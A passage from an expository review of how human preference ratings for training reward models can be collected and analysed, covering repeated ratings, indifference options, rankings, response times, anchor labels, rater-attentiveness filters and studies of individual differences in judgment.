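Single forced choices cannot distinguish any of these populations. Repeated ratings distinguish all but the last two, and the "no preference" button then separates those. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, in general, single forced choices reveal only the average preference, adding repeats reveals V, and adding a "no preference" option reveals how often raters have no preference. Measuring all three requires both additions. In the 60 per cent example, single forced choices are compatible with any share of indifferent responses from 0 to 80 per cent and any ICC from 0 to 1.

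The proof assumes that indifferent raters choose either answer with equal probability. If they tend to choose the longer answer instead, forced choices give a biased estimate of even the average preference.

Even with the right kind of data, having few ratings per question can bias the estimated ICC downward. The simplest estimate of V subtracts the squared average rating from the average product of repeated ratings. Noise inflates the squared average, so with n single ratings per question the estimated ICC is too low by about 1/n. With five ratings, a true ICC of 0.2 would be estimated as about zero on average. Saravanan and colleagues provide a correction.

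They also simulated questions for which a developer should respond in different ways, by averaging out the noise, personalising the answers or asking raters for more information. A rule that used 512 single ratings per question did little better than guessing. The rule chose reliably among the three responses once it also had up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 ratings with the extra option. But with 64 pairs the standard error of τ is still about 0.12, and their cut-off for personalising was only 0.15, so some mistakes on individual questions are inevitable. Their mathematical guarantee of a 95 per cent chance of the right decision on a single question requires far more data, about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single ratings with the simulated values.

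### Opposite tastes or indifference

The 60 per cent example has only one pair of answers. Under the logit rule, even comparisons of many different pairs can completely fail to reveal the types of raters if each rater gives only one anonymous rating.

Suppose answers differ only in brevity. In a polarised population, three quarters of raters have a weight of 1 on brevity and a quarter have a weight of −1. In a half-indifferent population, half have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 0. In both populations, 62 per cent of raters choose the briefer answer when it is one unit briefer, and 73 per cent when it is three units briefer. The percentages are the same in both populations at every difference in brevity, because one person who likes brevity and one who dislikes it together choose the briefer answer as often, on average, as two people who don't care.

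Asking each rater to pick the best of three answers, with brevity −1, 0 and 1, distinguishes the two populations. Raters with a strong taste in either direction pick the middle answer 24 per cent of the time, while indifferent raters pick it 33 per cent of the time. The polarised population therefore picks it 24 per cent of the time, and the half-indifferent one 29 per cent. With about 400 raters, this gap would reach two standard errors.

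Raheja and Pochhi state the general claim that pairwise comparisons do not identify the distribution of rater types, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. They credit this claim to Qin and colleagues, while Saravanan and colleagues credit a closely related result to Chidambaram and colleagues (2025). In the examples, the problem arises because the raters are unlabelled and some may have opposite tastes. If we knew that nobody disliked brevity, single comparisons could distinguish the two populations. If each rater made many comparisons under their own label, we could identify the people who consistently picked long answers.

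This condition is necessary but not sufficient, however. If all six rankings of three answers turn up equally often, there may be six types of rater with firm and different preferences, or one type that ranks at random. To tell which, an analyst has to assume something about how noisy a ranking is, or ask the same people again.

### How strongly people prefer an answer

Counting votes also ignores how much people care. Echenique and colleagues use response times to recover this information. In their drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up in a rater's mind until it reaches a boundary at b or −b, and the rater then clicks. The average speed and direction of the build-up, the drift v, is how much more the rater values A than B. The probability of choosing A is

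P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)),

so strong preferences produce choices that are both more consistent and faster.

Suppose b = 1, and 70 per cent of raters mildly prefer A (v = 0.5) while 30 per cent strongly prefer B (v = −2). A gets 52 per cent of the votes, even though the average v is −0.25, which favours B. We can detect this mismatch from response times, because the raters who strongly prefer B take about half as long as the others on average.

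Echenique and colleagues turn each rater's choice and response time into an estimate of that rater's preference, v. Very fast choices count heavily and slow ones hardly at all. Each estimate is extremely noisy, but their average across raters converges to the true average preference, even if each anonymous rater answers only once.

They tested the method on 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and $10 later. They treated the choices as anonymous and tried to recover the average of the weights they had estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 choices, both their method and an ordinary logit came close to the direction of that average. Their estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to it, an error of roughly 4 degrees, compared with about 0.994, or roughly 6 degrees, for the logit.

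The method estimates the average preference but not V. With one answer per person, it also cannot distinguish two raters with different tastes from one rater whose taste changes from day to day. It assumes that all raters are equally cautious, so they share the same b. Because b multiplies v in the choice formula, this assumption brings back the scale problem. The method estimates b mainly from the fastest responses, so a few careless clicks could distort the estimate. Reading two long answers takes much longer than comparing two sums of money, and most of that time is unrelated to how much the rater cares.

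Fang and colleagues instead approach the strength of preferences by asking how good each answer is on its own. In their model, the value of an answer varies around a mean r with a standard deviation s. Comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers, because doubling every r and s leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Two extra yes-or-no labels, called anchors, solve this by recording whether an answer reaches a low bar and whether it reaches a high one.

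For example, suppose the low bar, "acceptable", is at 0 and the high bar, "good", is at 1. If 84 per cent of labels call an answer acceptable and 50 per cent call it good, the normal curve gives r = 1 and s = 1. If 98 per cent call another answer acceptable and 50 per cent call it good, r is again 1 but s is 0.5. The two answers are equally good on average, but opinions of the first vary twice as much.

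This variation includes both lasting differences between raters and momentary noise, so anchors do not solve the problem of the 60 per cent. Separating the two would require the same raters to label the same answers again.

Fang and colleagues made the anchors in their experiments by splitting scores at two cutoffs. The scores came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from raters. On one standard benchmark, the accuracy of a small reward model trained on the MultiPref dataset rose from 72 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent with anchors. On another, the ordinary model scored 59 per cent, and the two anchored versions that were most accurate on the first benchmark scored 56 and 58. None of the competing models received the extra labels, so some of the improvement may come from the information about answer quality in those labels. Giving an ordinary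 reward model the same labels would test this.

### Treating disagreement as carelessness

An analyst can assume that all raters want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it, instead of asking them for more data. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) take this approach in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. Their model has one reward for everyone and multiplies it by a scale that depends on characteristics of the rater, such as age. As in the dispute over scale in consumer surveys, only the product can be estimated from the data. Liu and colleagues therefore require part of the formula for scale to be known in advance and not zero. If the known part is a constant, it may only set the units, for example by giving the least experienced raters a scale of 1. But the estimated part must not be able to reproduce the known part,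 or reward and scale again can't be separated. In simulations that followed the model exactly and used 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true values about 95 per cent of the time.

The simulations cannot test the assumption of a shared reward. Suppose younger raters choose the shorter answer 73 per cent of the time and older raters choose it 27 per cent of the time. A shared taste for brevity fits these data exactly if the younger group has a scale of 1 and the older group −1. Liu and colleagues interpret a negative scale as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour, but the older raters may just like longer answers. A shared taste for longer answers fits equally well if the two scales are swapped, so which group looks incompetent depends on which part of the formula the analyst fixed in advance.

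Cai and Li estimate how attentive each user of a chat service is. They propose showing users one answer from a stronger language model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users choose the stronger model's answer with probability μ, then user j chooses it with probability

1/2 + ηⱼ × (μ − 1/2),

where ηⱼ is attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. They estimate the distribution of ηⱼ across users with the expectation-maximization method that we met with latent classes. They then keep only the ratings of users who seem attentive enough.

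The data again determine only a product, so they don't separate attentiveness from μ. If users choose the stronger model's answer 60 per cent of the time, their attentiveness could be 1 with μ = 0.6, or 0.2 with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for everyone, and they suggest estimating it from a few dozen expert comparisons.

Even with a known μ, classifying individual users takes many comparisons per user. Suppose μ = 0.7, each user makes 20 comparisons, and we keep users who choose the stronger model's answer at least 13 times. We would discard 23 per cent of fully attentive users and keep 13 per cent of random clickers.

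More ratings would reduce these errors, but the filter would still discard users who carefully choose the weaker model's answers, perhaps because those answers are shorter. Shared-reward models make the same mistake with unusual demonstrators. Repeated ratings would distinguish the careful users, who would be consistent, from people who click at random.

### How people's judgments differ

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) examines how common such reversals are in judgments of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. Many of its roughly 20,000 participants judged only a small part of a large collection, as raters of language models do, though the study included no language-model answers.

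Higashi fitted models that estimate a few numbers for each person from some of their judgments, then predict the rest. The simplest model assumes that everyone has the same taste. A reweighting model lets people weight shared qualities differently, but assumes they all prefer the same direction on each one. A reversal model also allows opposite preferences.

For faces, the reweighting model was generally sufficient. For artworks, the reversal model predicted better, and 28 per cent of raters had preferences opposite to the population's on the main dimension, which ran from abstract to figurative art. The raters' weights formed a continuous distribution with one peak and no separate group of dissenters. Both a shared reward with a positive scale and a division into two types would describe these raters badly. Reversals were much rarer among 129 raters, mostly university students in Japan and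 China, who judged some of the same works, so the pattern was not a fixed property of the artworks.

Raters sometimes disagreed widely without differing in predictable ways. In smell ratings, 68 per cent of the variance remained after removing each rater's average and each smell's average. When people rated the same smells again, the remaining deviations correlated at only 0.31, so less than a third of the apparent personal taste recurred. The personal model predicted no better than the population average.

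### Simulated people as noisy as the real ones

A personal model can also fail to improve predictions because the data are too noisy, even when people differ. Higashi faced this problem in two experiments where people arranged faces on a screen so that faces with similar personalities were close together. The reweighting model raised the correlation between predicted and actual distances by 0.039 in Experiment 2, with 1,682 people, but by only 0.001 in Experiment 1, with 1,751 people. The small gain in Experiment 1 is not enough to conclude that the people in it all put the same weights on the same qualities.

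But their judgments were also less consistent. The split-half reliability, here the correlation between distances estimated from two parts of one person's trials, was 0.22 in Experiment 1 and 0.32 in Experiment 2. (It is not the share of variance due to real differences between people, because opinions that everyone shares also raise it.) Higashi therefore simulated people to find out what the analysis could have detected:

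1. Keep the design of the real experiment, including the number of trials per person.
2. Create people whose weights differ by a known amount.
3. Add noise to their judgments until their split-half reliability matches the real value.
4. Analyse the simulated data in the same way as the real data.

In simulations with reliability matched to Experiment 1, the reweighting model's gain was 0.000, even though the simulated people had different weights. Knowing each simulated person's true values would have raised the correlation by only 0.05 to 0.06. The null result could therefore reflect low statistical power, and it does not show that the real people were alike.

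Experiment 2 was more informative. When Higashi simulated people whose differences included reversals, the reversal model beat the reweighting model by 0.009, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.006 to 0.013. In the real data its margin was 0.002, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.006. Reversals as large as the simulated ones would probably have shown up in the real data.

The simulated people in Experiment 2 matched the real ones on one statistic, but the population's average judgments predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.30 for the real people. The real experiment therefore probably had less power than the simulation suggests. In the simulations, one of the two fitting methods also falsely favored the reversal model, which appeared better by 0.028 even when nobody had reversed preferences. This happened because the fitted reweighting model sometimes made no use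 of the information about individuals.

The same check would help a developer who finds that personalised reward models predict no better than a common one. In the last population in the table of four, half the raters pick A with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.4. If they do so across a family of similar questions, always predicting A is right 60 per cent of the time. Knowing each rater's type would raise this to 70 per cent, but with only two earlier answers per rater, the best possible prediction is right 62.4 per cent of the time. In a test with one new question for each of 300 raters, the standard error of that 2.4-point improvement would be about 2.6 points. The developer would probably see no clear benefit from personalisation, even though the two halves prefer different answers.
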